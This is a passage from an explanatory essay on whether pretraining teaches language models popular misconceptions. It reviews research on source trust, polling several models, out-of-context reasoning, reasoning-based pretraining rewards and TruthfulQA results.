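Later experiments with models of up to three billion parameters suggest that the result depends on whether a model can predict the error. When the wrong answer was chosen at random from a set of possible ones for each problem, the right solution had about 55 to 57 percent of the probability. When a visible digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, so that the model could learn which error to expect, the figure fell to about 43 to 45 percent. The right solution was still more probable than the error the digit indicated. Popular errors are highly predictable in this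 sense, since nearly everyone who writes about sugar highs makes the same claim.

Krestnikov also tried ordinary text. He altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, for instance changing every "France" to "Japan", and trained models on an even mixture of true and altered paragraphs. The models favored the true version in only 46 to 49 percent of comparisons.

This preprint is by one researcher, is mostly about artificial mathematics, and makes no claims about commercial models. Its false rules were also easier to learn than popular errors are, because nothing else in the training text bore on them, whereas a false belief about sugar appears alongside trial reports and a good deal of physiology. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that falsehoods are always harder to learn than truths.

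### Learning whom to trust

An optimist can argue from the quality of sources instead of their number. Where grounded text exists, a model may learn during training which kinds of source usually agree with that text. It might then rely on those kinds of source for questions that nobody has measured.

A few reliable sources could outweigh many weaker ones. In a weighted vote among independent sources, the best weight for a source that is right with probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose a model has learned from other questions that the ten documents denying the full-moon effect come from sources that are right 90 percent of the time, and the other ninety from sources that are right 55 percent of the time. The ten then have a total weight of about 22.0 and the ninety about 18.1, so the denial wins at odds of about 50 to 1. With eight documents against ninety-two, it would narrowly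 lose.

In 2024, Owain Evans gave a similar account of chatbots as weighing many human answers. In a simplified picture that he credits to the researcher Andrew Trask, the answer is a majority vote among the training documents, each weighted by how much its beginning resembles the question. Evans compares this to PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages.

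He also says the picture can't be entirely right, because models can solve elementary arithmetic problems that appear in no document.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed a way for models to learn such weights. They start from Andreas's view that text is written by authors with different beliefs. They hypothesize that authors who tend to be truthful also share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these authors into a truthful "persona" and, when it infers that persona from a prompt, answer as they would.

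They tested this on Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford, using Lin and colleagues' questions about misconceptions. They trained it on true answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39 percent of its answers truthful before training and 74 percent after. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10 percent. Training on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as training on the full set. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so Alpaca was not just learning to answer questions in general.

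Learning the facts about one misconception shouldn't reveal the facts about another, so the improvement suggests that Alpaca already had many of the right answers. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possible explanation. Many of the questions contain a false assumption, so a model that learned to say "no" more often would score higher without distinguishing true claims from false ones. On 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions, Alpaca's score rose only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error.

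In a second experiment, the researchers controlled who said what during pretraining by training a small model from scratch on equations from seven simulated authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an invented sign between 3 and 2 might truly mean addition, giving 5, while some authors treated it as subtraction and wrote 1. Three of the authors used all four operators, and the other four used only three. The researchers then tested how the model would complete equations with the fourth operator for those four authors.

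In one version, two of the three complete authors were reliable on every operator and the third was unreliable on every operator. The model then gave the true answer on the fourth operator for an author who had been right about three, and the false answer for one who had been wrong about three. In the other version, each complete author was reliable on only two operators, with little overlap, so no group of authors was generally truthful. The model made no consistent use of track records, and even tended to give the false answer for the author who had been right about all three.

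The optimist needs this kind of transfer, which depends on sources that are reliable in one area also being reliable in another. People often are, but not always. Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later claimed that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds, which trials have mostly failed to confirm.

The small model had also seen the true meaning of the fourth operator in other authors' equations. By probing its internal state, the researchers could recover both the true and the false answer, whichever kind of author had written the equation. Trust helped the model choose between answers it had already learned. Joshi and colleagues say that, under their hypothesis, a model could not extend truthfulness to topics where its training text contains no true statements.

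Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that training may teach a model to learn more from some sources than from others. If so, trust would affect which beliefs a model takes from its training text, as well as which it states.

Larger models seem to have learned opinions about real sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studies models that read images as well as text, and compares the credibility they assign to eight news outlets with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Agreement with those ratings is evidence that the models have learned one professional standard, which critics dispute, but does not establish that they can identify which outlets are accurate.

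Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models prompts containing contradictory information from invented sources. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from private individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. This weakens the case that better sources can correct a popular error, because such errors are usually repeated more often than their corrections.

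Models also respond inconsistently to what they are told about a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source with a stated success rate. Google's Gemma followed the source 1.3 percent of the time when the stated rate was 20 percent, and 58.6 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. GPT-5.4 changed its behavior much less. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model answering four-option questions both moved towards advice from a source that was supposedly right 25 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. They did so even when the stated rate was zero, which was a reason to choose a different answer.

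These experiments test trust in sources named in a prompt, but the reply to the skeptic requires trust learned in pretraining. They also provide little evidence about whether trust carries over from checkable claims to uncheckable ones. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a design aimed at that question, which gives invented informants identical track records and compares how far models apply those records to natural and to spiritual explanations of the same event. The task does not define which explanation is correct, so the design can measure how far trust extends but not whether extending it makes a model more accurate.

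### Reliable sources that are wrong or silent

Trusting good sources makes a model more confident in an error when those sources share it. Evans sums up this weakness of aggregation with the programmers' phrase "Garbage In, Garbage Out". In 1975, a model that had learned to rely on medical journals would have been more confident that stress causes ulcers than one that gave every document equal weight. Its trust would have been reasonable, since the same journals were right about most other things. The doctors Vreeman and Carroll describe all believed at least one medical myth, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to ulcers.

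Reliable sources may also not cover the question. Physicists don't publish papers on whether a broken mirror brings bad luck, and meteorologists may never have studied a local saying about the weather. Famous superstitions have at least been debunked, so a model that trusts encyclopedias can reject the one about mirrors. Where no trusted source covers a claim, there is no answer to give extra weight to. A model could still draw a conclusion from an effect's absence in the sources most likely to mention it, but doing so is a form of reasoning.

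So the third premise is too strong for errors that a recognizably reliable source has contradicted in writing, which probably include nearly every error on a list of famous ones. The premise is much more likely to hold for errors that experts share or ignore. Lists of popular errors contain few of those, for the reasons given earlier, so real cases to test it on are hard to find.

The training objective still rewards a model for predicting the popular answer on a forum, even if the model has learned that encyclopedias are more accurate. After pretraining, researchers gave Alpaca a reason to prefer the truthful answers.

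### Polling several models

Asking other models may not correct a shared error that one model has absorbed. Different companies train them, often with different methods, but on much of the same text.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that consulting more models can do little to correct an error. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

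Polling works better on some kinds of problem. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), researchers had one model produce twelve candidate solutions to each reasoning problem and used agreement with other models to choose among them. On the benchmark where this helped most, it picked a right answer 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for taking the first model's most common answer. The researchers attribute the gain to models making different errors. A hard calculation can go wrong in many ways, so two models that reach the same number have probably both done it correctly. But a yes-or-no question about sugar has only one wrong answer, so two models that get it wrong will agree.

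Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Consensus is Not Verification*, retitled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They asked five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. Each model answered every question 25 times at a given temperature, so pooling the five models' answers gave 125 votes per question.

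They tried a plain majority, several votes weighted by confidence or expected popularity, and a method called "surprisingly popular", which can in principle find a truth known only to a minority. In that method, people give both an answer and a guess at how others will answer. Suppose 80 percent of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95 percent to agree with them. The other 20 percent know that it isn't, and expect 80 percent to say it is. On average, people predict 92 percent support for Philadelphia, but it gets only 80 percent. The answer that Philadelphia isn't the capital is therefore more popular than predicted, so the method selects it.

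The surprisingly popular method would be an ideal way to correct a popular error without measuring anything, but models rarely contained the well-informed minority it needs. No method consistently beat a single answer from a single model, and on future events every method did about as well as a coin toss. On the expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular method's answer was right 80 percent of the time.

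Those expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept only questions that leading models failed. Single models got between 10 and 28 percent of them right, while guessing would get about 50, so reversing the answers from almost any method would have looked good. The expert set also had only 35 questions, and the other sets had 100 each. On the general facts, voting raised one model's score from 74 to 80 percent, but that gain is too small to distinguish from chance with so few questions.

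The models predicted other models' answers much better than they predicted whether those answers were true, as the skeptic would expect of systems trained to predict what people write. However, shared misconceptions can't explain all of the agreement. When the researchers showed models strings of random characters, which had no right answer, and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs still agreed noticeably more often than chance would explain. The measure of agreement already accounted for how often each model chose each letter, so those models must have responded to the same strings in similar ways.

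A poll of models also differs from a vote among the people who wrote the training text. A model's most probable answer is, in a sense, already the result of that vote, so asking the model 25 times mostly repeats the count. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9 percent of cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement to flag questions that need checking by a search, a tool or a person, because a unanimous vote can't show whether the models have all learned a fact or an error.

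## Whether pretraining rewards the reasoning that would correct an error

The skeptic's fourth premise is that pretraining doesn't reward the reasoning that could correct a popular error. The belief that nails keep growing after death is a good test of this premise. Vreeman and Carroll reported no measurements of nails on dead bodies, but anyone who knows some biology can work out that the belief is false.

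### From biology to a corpse

A nail gets longer because cells at its root divide and push older, hardened cells forward. Dividing cells need energy, which they get from glucose and oxygen in the blood. Blood stops flowing when the heart stops, so a dead person's nails must stop growing once the cells run out of fuel. Living fingernails grow only about a tenth of a millimeter a day, so even six more hours of growth would be invisible.

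A model can learn each of these facts in pretraining, because many textbooks and web pages state them. Few of those pages mention corpses, so the model would have to combine the facts and apply them to a dead body. Training rewards it for doing so only where the conclusion makes the next words easier to predict.

| Text | What the author writes | Does the conclusion help predict it? |
|---|---|---|
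| A forum post listing strange facts | Nails keep growing after you die | No |
| A horror story about an opened coffin | The corpse's nails have grown into claws | No |
| A textbook chapter on nails | Cells at the root divide | No, since the model needs only that one fact |
| A manual for forensic pathologists | Nails look longer because the skin has shrunk | Yes |
| An article about medical myths | Nails can't grow without a blood supply | Yes, but remembering a similar article works as well |

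Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 passages like those in the last two rows, and the conclusion raises the probability of one word in each from 0.2 to 0.6. That lowers the loss by about 1.1 nats per passage, or 1,100 in total. The general rule that tissue stops growing without blood also helps predict pages about frostbite, strokes and tight bandages. If there are a million such passages and the reduction is the same for each, the rule lowers the loss a thousand times as much as its application to corpses does. These figures are invented, but a general rule nearly always helps predict more text than any one of its applications.

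Training therefore gives a network a strong incentive to learn the rule but only a weak one to apply it to the dead. A weak incentive can still have an effect, since large models memorize some sentences that they have seen only a few times. But memorizing the sentence from the myth article would reduce the loss just as much as working it out. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, make the same point about questions that require two facts. The usual loss depends only on the answer, not on whether a model remembered it or reasoned its way there.

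The fourth premise could mean that pretraining never rewards reasoning at all, which is false. It could also mean that pretraining never rewards reasoning about a particular belief. That isn't quite true of the belief about nails, because forensic manuals exist, but it may be true of a local weather saying that no expert has discussed. Or it could mean that pretraining rewards a model for working out the truth but not for stating it. A model might use the biology to predict the manual and still complete the forum post with the popular belief, just as it can treat hospital tables and posts about the moon differently.

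### Reasoning that pretraining does reward

Plenty of text is hard to predict without reasoning. If a program sets a variable to 17, doubles it and prints the result, a model has to compute 34 to predict the output. Pretraining on proofs, court rulings and worked solutions to physics problems also rewards a model for following an argument to its next line. But it rewards the model for reaching the author's conclusion, so it also rewards following an astrologer's careful argument that Libras are friendly.

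Developers now add more reasoning to the training data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* that Olmo 3's developers included written-out reasoning in its second stage of training, and that Nvidia put examples in the style of later fine-tuning into the pretraining of its Nemotron 3 Nano model. They ask what happens to facts that appear in the training text only on their own, never inside a written argument. Facts about how nails grow are in roughly that position, since they rarely appear in arguments about whether nails grow on corpses.

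To find out, the researchers built an artificial world of 64 entities and eight relations. Each relation leads from each entity to another, which gives 512 facts. They trained a small model on every fact individually, and on reasoning examples that followed a chain of relations and gave the entity reached at each step. The reasoning examples used only some of the facts. The researchers then tested the model on chains containing at least one fact that had never appeared in a reasoning example.

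Training on a mixture of single facts and reasoning examples produced better accuracy on these chains than training on either alone. A model that has learned to combine some facts can therefore also combine facts it has only seen singly. Longer chains generally called for a larger share of single facts, partly because long reasoning examples use up the training budget while covering only some of the facts. All the facts in this world were true and the model wrote out every intermediate step, whereas a model predicting a forum post writes out no steps about blood and oxygen.

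### Inferring a fact that no document states

Out-of-context reasoning is when a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but the reasoning appears in neither its prompt nor its answer. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has probably combined Swift's birth year with that year's winner, since few people will have written that question down. The reasoning may happen inside the network as it answers, or during training as the network finds a compact way to store what it reads.

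*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) describes the best-known experiment on the second possibility. The researchers gave five real cities invented names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on statements giving their distances and directions from known cities. One statement might put City 50337 about 16,900 kilometers from Sydney. The city could then be anywhere on a large circle. A second distance narrows it to two points, and a third leaves only Paris. No document named the city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away.

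The researchers used about 5,000 statements per city and added some noise to the distances. After training, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time on average when asked what City 50337 was. It also gave the right local food a probability of 57 percent when the other options came from neighboring countries. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them, the model essentially failed. So the trained model had probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and doing the geometry when asked.

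In another of their tasks, the training text contained only the results of coin flips. To tell a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that does so 80 percent of the time, with 90 percent confidence, a model must combine at least 122 flips. The fine-tuned models weren't very accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the more biased coin gave a higher probability to 80 percent than those trained on the other coin. That difference was enough to identify which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

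These results refute a simple form of the fourth premise, because nobody trained the models to name the cities or state the biases. The models were trained only to predict distances and flips, and the hidden fact helped with every prediction. Training on hospital tables could similarly reward a model for learning whether the moon matters. Stating that an effect is absent would be harder, and neither experiment tested that.

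Treutlein and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 struggled with more complicated mathematical functions and did poorly, though better than chance, when each example came from one of two unnamed functions. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that every model it evaluated was weak at reasoning from facts learned in training, even when related facts had appeared next to each other. The same models reasoned easily from the facts when they were in the prompt. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the training text stated relations such as a < b and b < c, and the models had to judge whether a < c. They mostly beat chance but did not reason consistently.

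### Combining two facts without writing anything down

The argument about nails requires combining several facts in sequence, which seems harder than averaging many clues about one thing. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 models on a description of Pangolin, an invented chatbot that answers in German. In some documents, a company called Latent had released Pangolin. When the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", the models had to combine two documents to answer in German. They answered most inputs in German with one particular prompt, but scores were low overall.

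In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (early 2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues examined the internal processing of models as they completed phrases such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For some types of question, they found strong evidence that models first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder in this example, and then use stored information about his mother. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

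Balesni and colleagues ran a cleaner test with invented facts, which no model could have memorized. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 sets of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the sets, the training text also included a question combining the facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born. They withheld that question for the other 243 sets and used it as the test.

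All four models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. Without that step, their accuracy was no better than chance. It did not improve when the training controlled where in the network the facts were stored, or when the training pushed the network to identify the spouse internally.

Other changes did help. Llama 3, a model with eight billion parameters, could answer some combined questions when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught it that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 percent of the combined questions correctly without writing anything first.

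The result for facts in the same document is a problem for the optimist. Balesni and colleagues note that people put facts in the same document when they already know the facts are related. An article that discusses both nail growth and corpses probably states the conclusion already, so a model can copy it. The inference would be most useful where nobody has put the facts together, and these models did worst there.

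Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such failures in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind these models, from scratch on invented facts and on two-step questions that used some of those facts. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. The model eventually answered new two-step questions perfectly if both facts had already appeared in other two-step questions. But if the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model's accuracy stayed close to chance however long training went on.

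When the small model learned a single fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers learned only to output it. In a two-step question, the lower layers found the intermediate entity, and the upper layers had to look up the second fact, which they had never learned to do. The researchers fixed this by looping the network, so that the same layers ran again on their own output. The looped model could answer all the types of two-step question.

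A model may be better prepared for the argument about nails than this experiment suggests, because writers often use the facts about blood and oxygen to explain strokes, drowning and frostbite. An obscure fact that writers always state on its own would be harder for a model to use.

Larger models may also be overcoming the limitation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has answered some newly written questions that seem to need four or five steps, apparently without any written reasoning. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed at them. These tests were informal and covered a few dozen questions, but they make it risky to assume that failures in models with seven or eight billion parameters are permanent. They don't show whether Astra uses the ability during training to revise what it has read.

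### A conclusion that most of the text contradicts

In most of these experiments, no document contradicted the conclusion. Treutlein and colleagues' training text, for example, contained no claim that City 50337 was Madrid. With a popular error, thousands of pages state the wrong answer outright, so a model can retrieve "yes, nails keep growing" in one step but needs several steps of reasoning to reach the correct answer. Even a model that could complete those steps would still need something to make it favor the result over the answer it can retrieve.

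In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) comes closer to this situation by teaching models facts that contradict what they learned in pretraining. Suppose a model learned in pretraining which country a person comes from, and is then fine-tuned to say that she is a citizen of Japan. It answers "Japan" when asked about her citizenship, but when asked who is head of state of the country she is a citizen of, it often names the head of state of her old country.

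After ordinary fine-tuning, three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered about 30 percent of 213 such questions correctly. They had answered 51 to 54 percent correctly on the same questions with their original facts. In between a quarter and just over half of the errors, the models gave the new fact itself as the answer, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

Shi traced the problem to the middle layers of the network, where the model starts looking up the second fact. In one model, for 62 percent of the questions, the internal state at the end of this process was still closer to the old answer than to the new one. When Shi replaced that state with the one the model produces when it processes the new country's name in a neutral sentence, accuracy roughly doubled, to about 55 percent. Training the model to produce this state directly raised accuracy on the 213 questions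 to between 62 and 71 percent.

A model can therefore learn to state a correction but still reason from the error. It might learn to answer that nails stop growing at death, yet still advise an undertaker to trim a body's nails again after a week. Shi's experiments used fine-tuning with a few sentences per fact, so a correction that appears in many documents during pretraining might also change what the model reasons from.

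Training can also reward an inference about which documents to believe. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues gave models conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented sources, along with examples of how some of the chatbots behaved. When one source was always right about the chatbots in the examples, the models followed it for other chatbots 98 percent of the time. They followed it 92 percent of the time when it was right in 75 percent of cases, and 60 percent of the time when it was right in half of them, which left nothing to learn about which source to believe.

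*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as inference to an explanation, in which a source's reliability is the hypothesis that explains the examples. This inference can override a majority view only if other training text supports the reliable source. It can't help with beliefs that no such source has discussed, which are the subject of the skeptic's fourth premise.

### Rewarding thoughts during pretraining

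Some newer methods reward reasoning directly. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) proposes one in which a model writes a chain of thought before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. The model makes several attempts, and each earns a reward only if the predicted token matches the one in the document. The paper presents this as a way to get past surface correlations to the knowledge behind the text.

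*RLP* (2025) describes a more graded reward. For a thought $c$ written before the next token $x_t$, the reward is how much the thought raises the log-probability of that token:

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the same model that predicts without thinking. A thought that raises the probability of the right word from 0.2 to 0.6 receives a reward of about 1.1, the same amount that the conclusion about nails saved in each helpful passage. With this method, pretraining does reward reasoning, using the same documents that developers already use.

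The reward still depends on what the author wrote. Suppose someone on a forum asks whether nails grow after death, and 90 percent of those who reply say yes. Without thinking, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Writing a thought about cells and blood would lower this to 0.2, while writing one about what people on such forums usually believe would raise it to 0.9.

Under the reward in *RLP*, the thought about biology earns about −1.03 on average, and the thought about the forum earns about +0.12. Under the simpler reward, a model that follows the biology and predicts "no" would match the reply 10 percent of the time, and one that predicts "yes" would match it 90 percent of the time. A model could also write that nails stop growing but that this person probably thinks otherwise. This would earn as much as thinking about the forum alone, so stating the truth neither raises nor lowers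 the reward as long as it doesn't affect the prediction.

The same thought about biology does earn a reward on a page of the forensic manual. If it raises the probability of the correct statement from 0.6 to 0.9, the reward is about 0.41. Developers could therefore encourage reasoning about facts by applying these methods mainly to textbooks, trial reports and other grounded text. But this depends on such text existing and surviving their filters, and the skeptic claims in the first two premises that it often doesn't.

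Changing the size of the reward wouldn't remove this problem. Ordinary pretraining has the same effect, on average, as letting a model guess the next token and rewarding it only when it picks the one in the document. The reward is $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) builds on this equivalence and proposes increasing or reducing the reward for the document's token, and treating wrong tokens differently according to how highly the model ranked them. These changes may make a model explore more or less in later training, but "yes" would still count as the right token on the forum.

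### Reasoning when the model answers

Even if pretraining doesn't reward a piece of reasoning, a model can still do it later, when someone asks a question. Developers train many current models to write a chain of thought before answering. Writing out the steps removed most of the difficulty in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, and it also helped when Abreu and colleagues asked a model to combine facts from different experts.

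Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026) measured this benefit using Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a chain of thought from the same weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one is a poor way to measure it, because the two usually also differ in size, data and training. In the main comparison, versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters answered each of 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and other academic subjects eight times in each mode.

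With reasoning, the share of problems on which more than half of the models' answers were wrong fell from 36.9 percent to 13.6 percent, averaged over two model sizes and five sets of problems.

The errors that remained were more alike. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers, picked at random, were the same. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, this probability is

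$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

A model scores 0 if its six wrong answers are all different and 0.67 if five of them are the same. Reasoning raised the average score in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. On the ten-option questions, for example, the smaller model's score rose from 0.60 to 0.75.

Reasoning made the errors more alike even when Althoubi looked only at problems that the same model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. This held in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Althoubi ran this check because the problems a model still gets wrong when reasoning could be ones with a single tempting wrong answer. Many of the individual differences were uncertain, so the evidence is mainly that they all went in the same direction. Both models also belong to one family.

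More consistent errors make repeated answers less useful as a check. Agreement among the answers was a slightly better sign of correctness with reasoning switched off, though not on every set of problems.

None of Althoubi's problems was about a popular belief. On a yes-or-no question about nails, wrong answers always match, so the score can't rise. The study is more relevant to open questions, such as what causes stomach ulcers, where reasoning could turn several different mistakes into one. Finding out how reasoning affects answers about well-known misconceptions would require tests built around them.

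### When the premises come from the same text

A model that reasons about a popular error takes its premises from the same corpus it learned the error from. Reasoning can still help, because popular errors are usually narrow and the corpus isn't equally unreliable about everything. Most people who believe that nails grow after death have no false beliefs about the heart, and the text on circulation comes largely from people who have studied it.

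Suppose the argument about nails needs four facts, and the model has a 0.95 probability of getting each one right, independently of the others. It will get all four right about 81 percent of the time. A model that answers directly, in proportion to the posts on the forum, would be right only 10 percent of the time, so it gains a great deal by reasoning even though some of its facts may be wrong. If the probability for each fact is 0.8, the model gets all four right only 41 percent of the time, and an argument that needs more facts is even less likely to have them all right.

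Accurate premises are not always enough to correct an error. Sugar supplies energy and raises blood glucose, and children at parties are often wild. These facts make the sugar high sound plausible. But the body also keeps blood glucose within a fairly narrow range, so it is equally plausible that a slice of cake should make little difference to behavior. Someone reasoning from physiology could reach either conclusion, and needs the trials to choose between them. A model that has learned the trial results can reason from them, but then a measurement has corrected the error.

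For other beliefs, general knowledge provides almost no premises. A model could not have worked out from biology or economics what young Saudi men privately thought about women working. It could have reasoned that people often hide unpopular opinions, and so been less certain that the men shared the public view, but that wouldn't have shown how many disagreed.

A model that recalls the popular answer first may use the rest of its chain of thought to justify it. Althoubi found a possible sign of this early commitment in the smaller Qwen3 model. With reasoning off, high confidence in the final answer was a sign that the answer was right, but with reasoning on, it was a sign that the answer was wrong. Althoubi suggests that this confidence reflects how firmly the chain has settled on an answer. The larger model did not show this reversal.

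Reasoning can even strengthen an error when experts share the false premise. A model trained on text from 1975 would have learned that stomach acid kills bacteria, that stress increases acid, and that antacids relieve ulcers. Reasoning carefully from these claims, much as doctors did at the time, it could have concluded that stress causes ulcers and that an infection was very unlikely, and it might have reached that conclusion every time it was asked.

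## What tests of models on popular errors show

If the skeptic is right, models should repeat popular errors, and those tested in 2021 did. Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA, which tests for imitative falsehoods with 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, proverbs and conspiracy theories. The best model they tried answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person. Later models have done much better on this test and on most similar ones, but some of the tests are easier than they look.

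### What GPT-3 got wrong

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437 questions and added 380 that they had not tested on it. The scores therefore don't measure how often GPT-3 repeated popular errors in general. The human score came from one person who could look things up, so it doesn't measure how well people answer from memory.

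An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statement, so a model could score 100 percent by always answering "No comment". The researchers therefore also judged whether each answer was informative.

| GPT-3 version | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
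| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthful answers | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

As GPT-3 grew, its share of truthful answers fell by almost half, but its share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose slightly. The smaller versions often avoided falsehoods by giving useless answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The prompt that encouraged truthful answers nearly tripled their share, but mostly by making GPT-3 less informative. The person's answers were both truthful and informative 87 percent of the time.

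Larger models also did worse than smaller ones on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they couldn't give evasive answers, so useless answers don't explain the whole trend. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the true and false answers, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

Larger models might also have done worse because the questions' odd wording confused them. To test this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it an ordinary trivia or common-sense question, and larger models did better on the altered questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. In GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that the researchers had not used to select questions, truthful answers also fell with size, from 43.6 percent at 125 million parameters to 26.8 percent at six billion.

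This is good evidence that GPT-3 picked up popular errors from its training text, but it doesn't show that a lack of measurements was the reason. GPT-3 also produced the claim that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, although doctors have compared people who do and don't crack their knuckles and found no such link. The best model did worse than the person in almost every category, including the five largest, so its errors weren't confined to superstitions and other things nobody measures.

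### Larger models that do better

When results for newer models came in, Lin and colleagues extended the trend for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human preferences. If the trend continued in a straight line, a model with $10^{20}$ parameters, over 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48 percent on the multiple-choice version. They correctly expected faster progress. By January 2025, the test's creators thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they had tried, was probably close to human performance on a revised version.

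The multiple-choice version of the test was revised because testers had started showing a model all the options and asking it to choose, instead of comparing the probability of each answer separately. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The new version pairs one true answer with one false one. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which suggests that they had not been relying on this trick.

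The creators also reported that the old trend had ended even among base models, which now seemed to do better as they grew. They weren't sure whether this also holds when a base model writes its own answer. The improvement in base models is the TruthfulQA result most relevant to the skeptic's argument, because these models have had no post-training to correct them.

The change could have several causes. Newer training text may contain more corrections and more academic writing. The questions and answers have also been online since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. Finally, a base model given a multiple-choice question predicts text that resembles an exam, where the marked answer is usually correct. This makes the true answer the likely one, as it was in the hospital tables about the moon, but the same model could still repeat the error when continuing a forum post.

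If a base model picks the true answer because it has information about the subject, then pretraining taught it something more accurate than the popular belief, and the skeptic's conclusion would be false for these questions. But that information could easily have come from articles debunking the errors, so the result wouldn't extend to errors that nobody has debunked.

Base models still scored well below chatbots of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the chatbots' higher score comes from post-training. Joshi and colleagues had already found that training Alpaca on some TruthfulQA questions nearly doubled its share of truthful answers to the others. Developers may also have used TruthfulQA, or similar questions, while working on their post-training. Most other tests of popular errors use post-trained chatbots, so they can't show how much of a good score comes from pretraining.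 The experiment by Wen and colleagues, who tested models repeatedly during pretraining, is a rare exception.

### Clues in the wording

A model can also pick the true answer without knowing anything about the subject. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the revised version of TruthfulQA, which has 790 pairs of answers. They reduced each answer to six numerical measures of style, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. A simple classifier given only these numbers, without the question, told true answers from false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

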